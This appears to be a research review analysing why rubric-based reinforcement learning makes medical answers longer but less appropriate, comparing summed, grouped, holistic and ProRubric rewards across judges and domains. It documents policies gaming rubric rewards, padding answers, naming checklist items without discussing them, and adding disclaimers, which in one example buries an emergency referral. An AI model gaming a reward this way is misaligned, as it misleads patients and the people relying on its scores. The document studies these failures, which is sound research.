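| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
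| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Respect for a prohibition or limit | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |
| Correctness of what the answer claims | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |

Almost half of the gain came from criteria that require specific statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. A careful judge wouldn't mark such a criterion as met just because an answer mentions pregnancy and blood. The trained model was therefore conveying more of the medical content the rubric writers wanted, which fits the panel's higher ratings for completeness.

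Safety disclaimers carried less than a tenth of the rubric's weight but accounted for more than a fifth of the gain in score. Training made the model far more likely to include them, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly. Adding a line that tells the patient to see a doctor is easy, and it doesn't make the rest of the advice safer.

The policy also broke more of the rubrics' prohibitions, but this lowered its score by only about 0.3 points, compared with a total gain of 13.5. The penalty was too small to discourage the behavior that earned the other points.

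Whether a criterion is based on presence or absence is partly a matter of judgment. Mahmoud and colleagues count "uses clear, jargon-free language" as presence-based, although it could just as well mean avoiding jargon. But even if every style criterion were counted as absence-based, presence-based criteria would still make up 79 percent of the weight.

### More text and more false claims

As the answers grew longer, they made more factual claims, including more false ones. Presence-based scores correlated with answer length (0.53), the number of claims (0.44) and, less strongly, the number of false claims (0.20), but not with the share of claims that were false. This suggests that false claims increased because the answers made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be false. Absence-based scores did not correlate with length or the number of claims.

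Mahmoud and colleagues calculated these correlations by comparing each prompt's answers across eight checkpoints. They measured every value relative to that prompt's average, so differences between easy and hard prompts can't distort the result. But length and presence-based scores both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate even if neither affects the other. Comparing several answers from the same checkpoint would avoid this problem and also measure the covariance that determines the direction of the next training step.

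Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational and suggest changing the weights as a next step. Ryu and colleagues tried this by having the training judge raise the weight of absence-based criteria, sometimes to several times the highest weight in the rubric. The medical win rate rose only from 3.1 to 8.5 percent, and answers still averaged 9,106 characters. On HealthBench the win rate was slightly lower than with the original weights.

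This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that the rubrics have the right criteria in the wrong proportions. Most absence-based criteria forbid a particular mistake, such as inventing an eligibility rule, and a long answer can avoid that mistake and still be full of padding. However, the test was imperfect because the judge chose new weights for each answer, so answers to the same prompt could be scored on different scales.

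Adding the missing criteria didn't help much either. In another run, Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria to every rubric, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. The medical win rate was 4.3 percent. Two criteria among more than 30 probably have little influence, and a policy that almost never writes a fully necessary and correct answer gets no credit for coming closer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a competing explanation, that the problem lies in adding up separate verdicts rather than in the choice of criteria.

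### The instructions to the judges

The rubric-free judges had general instructions about what makes a good answer, but no rubric for the particular prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues' judging instructions list conciseness and relevance among the five qualities to rate and mention padding under both, so a wordy answer can lose points twice. Under the same instructions, an answer that lists many items with several errors should score below a shorter one that is fully accurate.

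The factual correctness scale also penalizes long answers, because it counts errors rather than measuring the share of claims that are wrong. One or two minor errors give a score of 5, and five or more false claims give a score of 1. Suppose one claim in ten is false. An answer with 20 claims has two errors and scores 5, while an equally reliable answer with 50 claims has five errors and scores 1. The factual correctness score could therefore have fallen by 0.85 without the model becoming less accurate per claim. For a patient who might act on any of those claims, though, the number of errors may well be the right measure.

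The evaluation prompt can decide the result. Ryu and colleagues evaluated several models twice, once with the prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues and once with another from earlier work. A model trained with one of their modified rewards wrote medical answers that averaged 6,748 characters, nearly three times the length of the starting model's. It won 20.7 percent of comparisons with the starting model under the first prompt and 88.6 percent under the second. They left ordinary rubric training out of the second evaluation because it had done so badly in the first, so nobody knows whether its result would also have changed.

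The answers that sign off and start over had a win rate of 3.1 percent, probably because they have a fault that most readers would see. It is less clear whether readers would object to the 5,778-character answers in the main experiment. The experts who compared research plans noticed that the trained model's plans were more complex and still preferred them for being more thorough. Patients or doctors might also prefer the longer answers, or they might agree with the panel. The panel's check against experts covered only single criteria, so it can't settle this. Finding out would take a few hundred blind comparisons of whole answers by people who had no instructions about length.

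## Whether summing the criteria causes the decline

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics leave out, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. When each criterion earns its own points, an answer can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras. In the paper's medical experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, keeping the criteria identical and changing only how their verdicts were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. So summing seems to contribute to the decline, but it leaves much of it unexplained.

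### Higher coverage, lower appropriateness

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts, with three runs at each size. Each run lasted 300 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty, and Doubao-mini judged the answers during training. Answers could have up to 8,192 tokens, about four times the limit Mahmoud and colleagues used, but the reward shrank once an answer passed 4,096 tokens.

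With the criteria summed, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, as scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. RuscaRL, which also sums the criteria, ended with an appropriateness of 26.7, close to the 4B model's 26.0.

Most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 training steps, so stopping there would have avoided less than half of it. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, appropriateness on 300 test prompts fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint and ended at 23.8.

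One test prompt is, in full, "My baby has a fever." Physicians wrote two criteria for it. The first requires a referral that is urgent enough without being alarmist, and not so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The second requires the answer either to request the missing details that determine whether this is an emergency or to give advice for each likely situation. The trained policy's answer was 10,890 characters long, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded it as failing both criteria. In another published example, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

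### What each criterion pays

Suppose a rubric has four criteria with equal weights. One is correct triage, which means deciding how urgently the patient needs care, and the policy gets it right with probability 0.3. The other three are easy, and the policy meets each with probability 0.5. Under a sum, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{sum}}]=\frac{0.3+0.5+0.5+0.5}{4}=0.45$$

Raising any one of the four probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.025, so triage pays no more than an easy criterion.

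Now suppose the answer earns the reward only if all four criteria hold. If the criteria are independent, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{all}}]=0.3\times0.5\times0.5\times0.5=0.0375$$

Raising an easy criterion from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.0075 to the reward, while raising triage from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.0125. Improving triage, the hardest criterion, now increases the reward most, because an otherwise complete answer is most likely to miss it.

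For a rubric divided into several groups, write $v_k$ for group $k$'s share of the total weight and $p_j$ for the probability of meeting criterion $j$. If a group counts only when all its criteria hold, the gain from improving criterion $i$ in that group is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{group}}]}{\partial p_i}=v_k\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

where the product covers only the other criteria in group $k$. A fact on its own earns little if the policy usually fails the rest of the group, and the last missing piece of a nearly complete group earns a lot.

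Rewarding the policy only when all four criteria hold doesn't make it work on triage first. If the same amount of training raises an easy criterion by 0.1 but triage by only 0.02, working on the easy criterion adds five times as much reward under the sum and still three times as much under the all-or-nothing reward. The two rewards differ more once the policy meets the three easy criteria every time. With triage still at 0.3, the sum then gives the policy 82.5 percent of the maximum reward, and another 0.1 of triage adds 0.025, the same as before. The all-or-nothing reward gives it 30 percent, and another 0.1 of triage adds 0.1.

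This explains why a policy might neglect triage, but not why it would get worse at it, since nothing in the sum rewards dropping the decision. The explanation also depends on how GRPO compares sampled answers. An answer with all three easy items and no triage scores 3/4, and one with correct triage and a single easy item scores 2/4, so GRPO makes the first more likely and the second less likely. If all four criteria had to hold, both would score 0. Extra material can also make a decision hard to find even when it is still in the answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its derivation as an argument about the objective, not a proof of what training will do.

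Gunjal and colleagues instructed their rubric writer to treat a criterion as "Essential" if omitting it makes the response invalid. But they gave Essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and Optional criteria a weight of 0.3, so in a summed score, meeting four Optional criteria more than makes up for missing an Essential one.

### Other ways to combine the same criteria

The simplest alternative to summing in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. The judge gets the criteria in their original wording and passes a group only if every criterion in it holds. In another alternative, holistic aggregation, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10.

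The paper's own method, ProRubric, starts from the same groups. Once, before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrites each group as a short paragraph about what a good answer achieves. The paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes an answer fail the whole group no matter what else it contains. Each group keeps the combined weight of its original criteria.

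One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233, and ProRubric turns them into four paragraphs:

| Paragraph | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a possible emergency | 59 | 25% |
| Covers the possible causes | 118 | 51% |
| Describes the tests to expect | 36 | 15% |
| Communicates clearly | 20 | 9% |

ProRubric adds up the scores for its paragraphs, so an answer that fails the emergency paragraph can still earn 75 percent of the reward. Criteria within a paragraph can no longer compensate for one another, but paragraphs still can. An answer also fails the emergency paragraph if it leaves out advice on whether to eat or drink, even if it sends the patient straight to hospital. Most doctors would probably forgive that omission rather than treat it like a missed emergency.

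### Editing answers before any training

If the sum creates a bad incentive, it should exist before training starts. To check, the researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical prompts, made one edit at a time and recorded how much each reward changed. The changes below are on a scale with a maximum reward of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Holistic score | ProRubric |
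|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

When the criteria are summed, naming an item raises the score by 7.3 points and deleting the key advice lowers it by 0.9, so an answer that replaces its main recommendation with a medical term should score much higher. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning adds about a point, which suggests that rewriting alone raises the score slightly and that the deletion itself lowers it by closer to 2 points, still far less than naming an item adds.

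Grouping the criteria removes the reward for names but doesn't make the key advice worth more points. Deleting that advice lowers the score by 0.8 points with grouped criteria and by 2.2 with ProRubric. One reason may be that the untrained model seldom completed a group. If an answer had already failed the group, deleting its best sentence would not lower the score further.

Deleting the key advice also lowers the summed score by suspiciously little. With about 30 criteria in a rubric, an average criterion is worth around 3 points, and the advice should satisfy at least one, so deleting it should lower the score by about 3 points or more. The advice may have appeared twice in the answer, or the original answer may never have met the criterion. The judge may also have kept giving credit for advice that was no longer there. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this kind of error "vacuous credit" and tests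 whether judges still pass a criterion after the evidence for it is gone. If the judge made this error here, part of the bad incentive comes from the judge, and adding up the verdicts differently would not remove that part.

In the needless test, no criterion penalizes the needless material, so the summed score does not fall, but the holistic score drops by 4.5 points. A judge that gives one score for the whole answer seems to apply standards beyond those in the rubric. Switching to holistic aggregation therefore changes which qualities influence the reward, even though the rubric's text stays the same.

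### Training with each reward

The next table gives the results for the 4B model after training, averaged over three runs. Appropriateness and coverage are DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
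| Same criteria, holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single paragraph | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping the original criteria is the clearest test, because it adds no new text and gives the judge little room to apply its own standards. It raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, recovering 32 percent of the loss. The worst of its three runs scored 31.9 and the best run with the sum scored 28.4, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though three runs are not many. The gain also didn't come from learning less, since coverage rose more than with the sum.

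The results for the 8B model were similar. Grouping recovered 11.4 of the 33 points lost, ProRubric recovered 16.3, and the holistic score recovered 18.1. At this size, the holistic score did slightly better than ProRubric, and it needs no grouping or rewriting.

Strict scoring seems to matter less than we would expect from the derivation. The version of ProRubric that gives partial credit for a half-finished group performed about as well as the all-or-nothing version. So did the holistic score, which has no groups. None of the better rewards gives separate credit for each criterion.

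Merging all the criteria into one paragraph gave the same appropriateness but less coverage. In about two thirds of the sampled groups in those runs, every response received the same reward, so those groups gave GRPO no training signal. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score in all three paired runs, by 0.9 to 4.0 points and 2.3 on average, so the clauses help modestly at most. The removal was incomplete because it deleted only sentences with recognisable failure wording.

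Even the best of these rewards left the policy about 17 points below the starting model. In the repeated runs with saved checkpoints, the policy trained with ProRubric had fallen only slightly by step 50, to 50.3, but it ended at 35.3. ProRubric delayed and reduced the decline but did not stop it. On the fever prompt, the ProRubric policy wrote 5,277 characters, about half as much as the policy trained on the sum, and met both physician criteria. Its average answer was still more than three times as long as the starting model's.

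### Length, weights and the KL penalty

Halving the response limit shortened answers by 42 percent, from 11,700 characters to 6,800, but barely changed appropriateness. This rules out the simple idea that appropriateness falls in step with length. However, the shorter answers were still more than twice the starting length, so the test doesn't show what would happen if answers were scored on the sum but limited to 3,000 characters, where each extra fact would take space from something else.

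Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of the 13.5 percent of criteria tagged as critical, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and gave a weight of −1 to criteria that asked for needless tests. Appropriateness ended at 25.3, slightly below the result with the original weights. If all the criteria started with equal weights, the critical ones would carry about 38 percent of the points after this change, so a policy could still earn well over half of the reward from other criteria. Ryu and colleagues were similarly disappointed when they raised the weights of absence-based criteria. Some other set of weights might still work, but moderate reweighting looks like a poor remedy.

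A strong enough KL penalty must limit the damage, but the question is how much of the benefit survives.

| KL weight | Sum: appropriateness | Sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

When the criteria were summed, a weak penalty removed most of the coverage gains and hardly improved appropriateness. The strongest penalty restored most of the appropriateness but kept only a third of the coverage gain, with answers of about 4,100 characters. It worked mainly by preventing the policy from learning much. ProRubric at a weight of 0.01 kept more coverage than the strongest penalty did, at nearly the same appropriateness.

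Before running this test, the researchers predicted that ProRubric would lead the sum by at least 10 points at a weight of 0.005 and at least 5 at 0.04. It led by 11.1 points at 0.005, as predicted, but by 4.3 at 0.04, just short of the prediction. Its lead at 0.01 was much larger, at 20.1 points, but they had made no prediction for that weight.

### Training on selected answers

Supervised fine-tuning on RubricHub's selected answers, the highest-scoring of six attempts, instead raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3 at 4B and from 62.5 to 75.6 at 8B. Coverage also rose, to about the same level as with ProRubric, but the fine-tuned models did badly on science exams.

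*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that rubric data does harm only when its criteria are summed into a reward. Its fine-tuning result shows that the same answers can have both high rubric scores and good judgment. But fine-tuning differs from reinforcement learning in more than the reward. The fine-tuned model imitates answers that some other process produced, and if those answers were well organised, it will learn their organisation along with their content.

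The amount of selection also differs. Picking the best of six answers selects only mildly for a high rubric score, while 300 steps of reinforcement learning can push the policy towards answers that the starting model would hardly ever write. If the scores used to pick the best answer were weighted sums, as RubricHub's format suggests, summing did no visible harm under mild selection. That fits the covariance argument, in which a score that is a good guide to quality among ordinary answers can be a poor guide among the answers that maximise it.

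Appropriateness also fell under on-policy self-distillation, which does not use a summed reward. In this method, a teacher model is given the rubric, and the policy learns to match the teacher's predictions on the policy's own answers. Appropriateness fell by 12.4 points to 41.7, and coverage fell to 25.6. The method used a smaller generation budget and a different training objective, so the results are only loosely comparable. Still, they suggest that summing the criteria is not the only way rubric training can reduce appropriateness.

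### How much depends on the judge

All three judges that scored the medical answers found that training on the sum reduced appropriateness, but they disagreed about the size of the loss. (GPT-5.6-luna appears to have scored one run per method, while the other columns average three.)

| Training reward | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna | Doubao-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 33.7 | 78.0 |
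| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 14.4 | 69.8 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 22.4 | 73.9 |
| Same criteria, holistic score | 36.7 | 21.6 | 77.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 20.3 | 75.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 20.1 | 78.7 |

The loss is 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8.2 with Doubao-lite. With Doubao-lite, the decline is moderate, the holistic score almost entirely removes it, and ProRubric with partial credit even ended slightly above the starting model. With the other two judges, every policy trained by reinforcement learning on a rubric reward without a KL penalty stayed far below the starting model.

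Doubao-lite deserves less trust here because it belongs to the same family as the training judge, so the policy may have learned to write in ways that both models overrate. It also tended to favour the longer of two variants. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' labels about as well as the average physician did, but that check used answers written before any of this training. The size of the loss is therefore much less certain than its direction.

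Changing the aggregation helps according to every judge's scores. Grouping the original criteria recovers 32 percent of the loss by DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, 41 percent by GPT-5.6-luna's and 50 percent by Doubao-lite's. Which alternative scores best depends on the judge, and the alternatives differ little, so these results are a weak basis for choosing ProRubric over a plain holistic score.

Judging without a rubric gives similar results. In medical comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the starting model over the one trained on the sum 65.7 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna did so 93.6 percent of the time. Against the ProRubric model, the starting model won 33.1 and 80.2 percent of the time, respectively. ProRubric therefore did better than training on the sum with both judges, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric model over the starting model more often than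 not.

### Credit without its prerequisite

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found a related fault in the weighted sum. It counts every criterion, even one that should apply only when another is met. For example, an answer shouldn't earn credit for using evidence well if the evidence is wrong, or lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer if it gives no medical advice.

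Their method, GEAR, has a language model mark such dependencies before training. It then reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite looks doubtful. If criterion $i$ has one prerequisite $j$, the adjusted score is

$$\hat q_i=p_i\,\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the judge's confidence that criterion $i$ holds, $\hat q_j$ is the adjusted score of the prerequisite and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. For a strong prerequisite, $\lambda$ is 0.2. Suppose the judge is 90 percent confident that an answer uses its evidence well but only 10 percent confident that the evidence is correct. The sum counts 0.9 for the first criterion, and GEAR counts about 0.25. If the confidence in the evidence were 45 percent, GEAR would count about 0.50, while a strict rule that treats anything below half as a failure would count nothing.

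That difference matters in practice because judges are often unsure. On 500 held-out HealthBench conversations, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.7 after training with the sum, 54.6 with strict gating and 62.9 with GEAR. The three methods ranked in the same order for Llama-3.1-8B. Strict gating was meant to improve on the sum but did worse, probably because it discarded credit that answers had earned. The grouped criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are also strict but still beat the sum, so the harm from strictness may depend on how a rubric's criteria are linked.

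Lv and colleagues also tried keeping the sum but writing the conditions into the criteria themselves. For example, a criterion might give credit for using evidence only if the evidence was correct. Averaged over three benchmarks and both models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Better wording alone therefore achieved more than half of GEAR's improvement, so it can avoid some of the trouble that seems to come from summing.

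Annotators compared GEAR's answers with those from the plain sum, without knowing which was which, and preferred GEAR's in 72.9 percent of the pairs that weren't ties. They judged how well the answers seemed to follow the rubric, not whether a medical expert would act on them. The main scores also come from benchmark rubrics of the same kind as the training rubrics. The study therefore supports the claim that a plain sum gives credit in the wrong places, but it provides little evidence about qualities that no criterion lists.

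Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, independently noticed the compensation problem while training a model to answer questions about images. They set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. The trained models improved on their benchmarks, but the method also changed several other things, including how it checked verifiable criteria, so the gain can't be attributed to this rule.

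### Two faults that can occur together

The ibuprofen rubric from earlier shows how summing the criteria and leaving some out can both contribute to the decline. Its criteria could be split into two groups, one covering the risk, the alternative and the pharmacist, with a combined weight of 6, and the other covering the drug class and hydration, with a weight of 2.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped |
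|---|---|---|
| Short, with all three important points | 6/8 | 6/8 |
| Long, with everything | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| Long, but with no alternative to ibuprofen | 6/8 | 2/8 |

Summing the criteria gives the long answer with no alternative the same score as the good short one. Grouping the criteria fixes this, because background information can no longer make up for the missing advice. But the long answer that has everything still wins despite its padding. To change that result, the rubric needs a criterion that an answer can fail for being padded, or the judge has to consider padding without being asked.

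The fever case looks more like the second fault. One of the two physician criteria penalizes a referral that is hard to find or follow, so a policy could fail it even after making the right decision. It is unclear from the published account which part of the criterion the answer failed. Appropriateness scores combine missed decisions with decisions that were made but hard to find, so they can't be used to measure how often the policy gave up a decision for points on other criteria, which is what the compensation argument is about.

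*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides stronger evidence that summing the criteria causes the decline than Mahmoud and colleagues could draw from the high share of presence-based criteria, because it changed the aggregation and measured the result. The same wording produced better answers when the judge had to apply the criteria in groups, which an incomplete rubric can't explain by itself. Summing the criteria can't explain the roughly 19 points still missing at 4B after that change, although adding up the groups may account for some of them.

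The content of the rubric also contributes to the decline. When the criteria were summed, adding a single criterion about answering what was asked raised appropriateness by about 8 points, nearly as much as grouping did. A developer who changes only the aggregation or only the list of criteria should therefore expect to reverse only part of the decline.

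## Why medicine, science, dialogue and writing come out differently

Rubric training has done the most measured harm in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained Qwen3-4B separately on science, dialogue and writing, again with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. Science and dialogue answers became less appropriate, but the decline was much smaller than in medicine, and writing improved.

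### Four subjects, one set of criteria

HealthBench's physician criteria don't apply to short stories, so the comparison uses the four general criteria described earlier: the response should address the main request first, fit the user's circumstances, leave out unhelpful material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the judge, and each criterion is worth 25 points out of 100. The two-page ibuprofen answer would probably fail the first and third criteria, because it opens by defining the drug class and later gives unrequested advice on salt and sleep.

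The researchers fixed this evaluation before training finished, so they had little room to pick a measure that suited the results. Each domain has 200 prompts, taken from HealthBench for medicine, Arena-Hard for dialogue, ResearchQA (a benchmark of scholarly questions) for science, and two benchmarks for writing.

The table shows the average change over three training runs and the results of rubric-free comparisons between whole answers. The three counts for each judge are the numbers of pairs in which it preferred the trained policy, preferred the starting model, or had no stable preference.

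| Domain | Score before training | Change | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | 71 / 136 / 93 | 16 / 229 / 55 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | 262 / 3 / 35 | 15 / 151 / 134 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | 138 / 45 / 117 | 99 / 81 / 114 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | 292 / 0 / 8 | 266 / 4 / 30 |

All three runs moved in the same direction within each domain. The drop in medicine is close to the 28.1 points lost on the physicians' criteria, so it doesn't depend on one particular list of criteria, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

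Padding alone can't explain the medical result. The criterion on redundant material is worth only 25 points, so the medical answers must also have got worse on at least one of the other three criteria. In dialogue, most of the drop in score was on the redundancy criterion.

However, language models don't agree very well about what counts as padding. Ryu and colleagues compared five candidate judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on 40 medical answers. The correlations were 0.35 to 0.58 for whether each sentence was necessary, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for preferences between whole answers. The dialogue decline rests mainly on one model's ratings of redundancy, so its size is uncertain.

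The whole-answer comparisons agree with the criteria in medicine and writing. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy even though its score had fallen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in about three quarters of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna in 55 percent, a small margin that could be due to chance.

### Opposite verdicts on science

In science, the two judges favored opposite models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy's answer in 262 of 300 pairs. GPT-5.6-luna left 134 pairs undecided and chose the starting model's answer in about 90 percent of the rest, or about half of all pairs.

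DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognized the padding even in the trained answers it preferred, passing at most 1 percent of them on the redundancy criterion, compared with 35 to 42 percent for the starting model. Across all the science prompts in this comparison, the pass rate fell by 35 to 36 points for redundancy and by 14 to 18 points for fitting the user's context, but rose by 1 point for answering the main request. The trained policy's score on ResearchQA, which measures coverage of rubric points, rose from 51.8 to 62.9.

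The answers had become more complete and less focused, and the judges seem to price that trade differently. As a simple model, suppose a judge prefers the trained answer whenever

$$\lambda\,\Delta C>\Delta P$$

where $\Delta C$ is the gain in coverage, $\Delta P$ is the increase in padding, and $\lambda$ is how much extra padding the judge will accept for one more unit of coverage. Two judges can agree exactly on $\Delta C$ and $\Delta P$ and still choose different answers because they have different values of $\lambda$.

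The same judge can also prefer the trained model in one subject and the starting model in another without changing its standards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly preferred the starting model in medicine, where coverage had risen by only 5.5 points while answers had become almost four times as long.

Under their instructions, the judges consider whether an answer addresses the question, fits the person asking, is accurate and avoids unnecessary length, in that order of importance. The instructions don't specify how much extra length a more complete answer can justify.

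Both judges prefer the trained policy's writing and the starting model's medical answers, so it is reasonable to say, based on language models' judgments, that training made the writing better and the medical answers worse. Whether it improved the science answers may depend on the reader. Someone drafting a literature review may want every method that researchers have tried, while a student who needs one method explained would have to search for it among the others. A claim that training raised or lowered the overall quality of science answers should therefore name the reader, or at least the judge.

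It is also possible that one judge is simply wrong, for instance because it overrates long answers. Human readers would have to settle that.

In two other studies, GPT-5.4's judgments on science agreed with GPT-5.6-luna's. When Ryu and colleagues tested their trained science model on ResearchQA, its coverage rose from 48.3 to 64.4 percent, but GPT-5.4 preferred its answers to the starting model's only 16.1 percent of the time. In the science runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers for completeness and the starting model's for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. The split over science may be partly a difference between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's judges, although both teams trained a different model from the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so the answers being judged also differed.

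### Two ways to earn points by adding text

To find out why the domains differ, the researchers repeated their editing test on 300 training prompts from each. As before, one edit names a checklist item without discussing it. In the ibuprofen case, it might add the words "renin–angiotensin system". Another edit adds correct, relevant material that nobody requested, such as a paragraph on how that system controls blood pressure.

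| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding substance | Naming edits that left the reward unchanged | Change in redundancy pass rate after adding substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 37 of 300 | −25.0 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 66 of 300 | −33.6 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 71 of 300 | −37.5 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | 195 of 300 | −31.9 |

Naming what a criterion covers raises the score substantially only in medicine, and the effects in writing and science are too small to distinguish from zero. A medical criterion may require only that an answer mention something. One science criterion requires the answer to derive a threshold energy from the four-momentum invariant, a quantity in relativity, so naming the invariant isn't enough to meet it.

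Adding substance raises the rubric score in every domain. It is also harder to object to than naming, since the added text is true and some readers would learn from it. But it makes answers fail the redundancy criterion even more often than naming does.

This material earns points even though, by the researchers' description, no criterion asks for it. A careful judge should give it no credit. The additions may have met some listed criteria by accident, which is easy when a rubric has 30 of them. Or the training judge may have given credit for text that was merely on topic. The test doesn't show how much of the reward came from such errors.

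*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that these incentives account for most of the pattern across domains. They fit medicine, which has the highest reward for both kinds of addition and the largest fall in appropriateness. But they don't predict the order of the other three. Science has the lowest reward for both, so it should have fallen least, yet it fell further than dialogue. The reward for substance is slightly higher in writing than in dialogue, yet writing improved.

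The problem may partly be that raw rewards aren't comparable across domains. GRPO divides advantages by the spread of scores within a group, so a reward of 10.8 points when sampled answers score similarly can change the policy as much as 22.7 points when scores vary widely. Dividing each domain's figures by its typical spread would give a fairer comparison.

Grouping the criteria also tests the explanation, because in medicine it removed the reward for naming. Only one run per domain allows this comparison. Grouping recovered 11.0 of the 31.1 points lost in medicine but only 2.6 of the 11.2 lost in science, where naming had never been rewarded. These results fit the explanation, but grouping also recovered the entire 7.4-point loss in dialogue, where naming brought little reward, so summing the criteria must do harm there in some other way.

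In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points on average over three runs, more than plain grouping did. Rewriting the criteria one by one in ProRubric's style recovered only about 2 points. The benefit therefore seems to depend on both the grouping and the new paragraphs about what a good answer achieves. Those paragraphs may add standards that the original criteria lacked.

### Why writing might improve

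Writing improved, although the edits alone suggested it would get worse. The researchers do not establish why, but suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

The paper's follow-up test gives this idea little support. It compared appended and integrated versions of the same material at similar lengths, and the reward was nearly the same in medicine (41.4 and 40.3 points) and in science (19.5 and 18.4). In writing and dialogue, the two versions differed by 4 to 12 points, but the integrated ones were about 14 to 17 percent longer. The matched samples were small, at 35 to 108 prompts per domain.

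The covariance argument suggests another explanation. Editing an answer shows how the reward changes when that answer gets longer, whereas training compares several answers the model wrote itself. If the starting model's stories and reports often ignored part of the request, the high-scoring samples would mostly be the ones that did what the user wanted, and padding would matter less. Writing did have the lowest starting score of the four domains. Breaking down the gain in writing by criterion, as the researchers did with the loss in science, would help test this explanation.

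A policy that learns to write more may also serve users better in writing than in the other domains, because a user who asks for a long report wants more text. According to Li and colleagues, RubricHub's writing prompts come from collections such as LongWriter and LongWriter-Zero, which concern long texts. The four criteria also fit some writing tasks badly, since a poem has few claims to sort into supported and uncertain.

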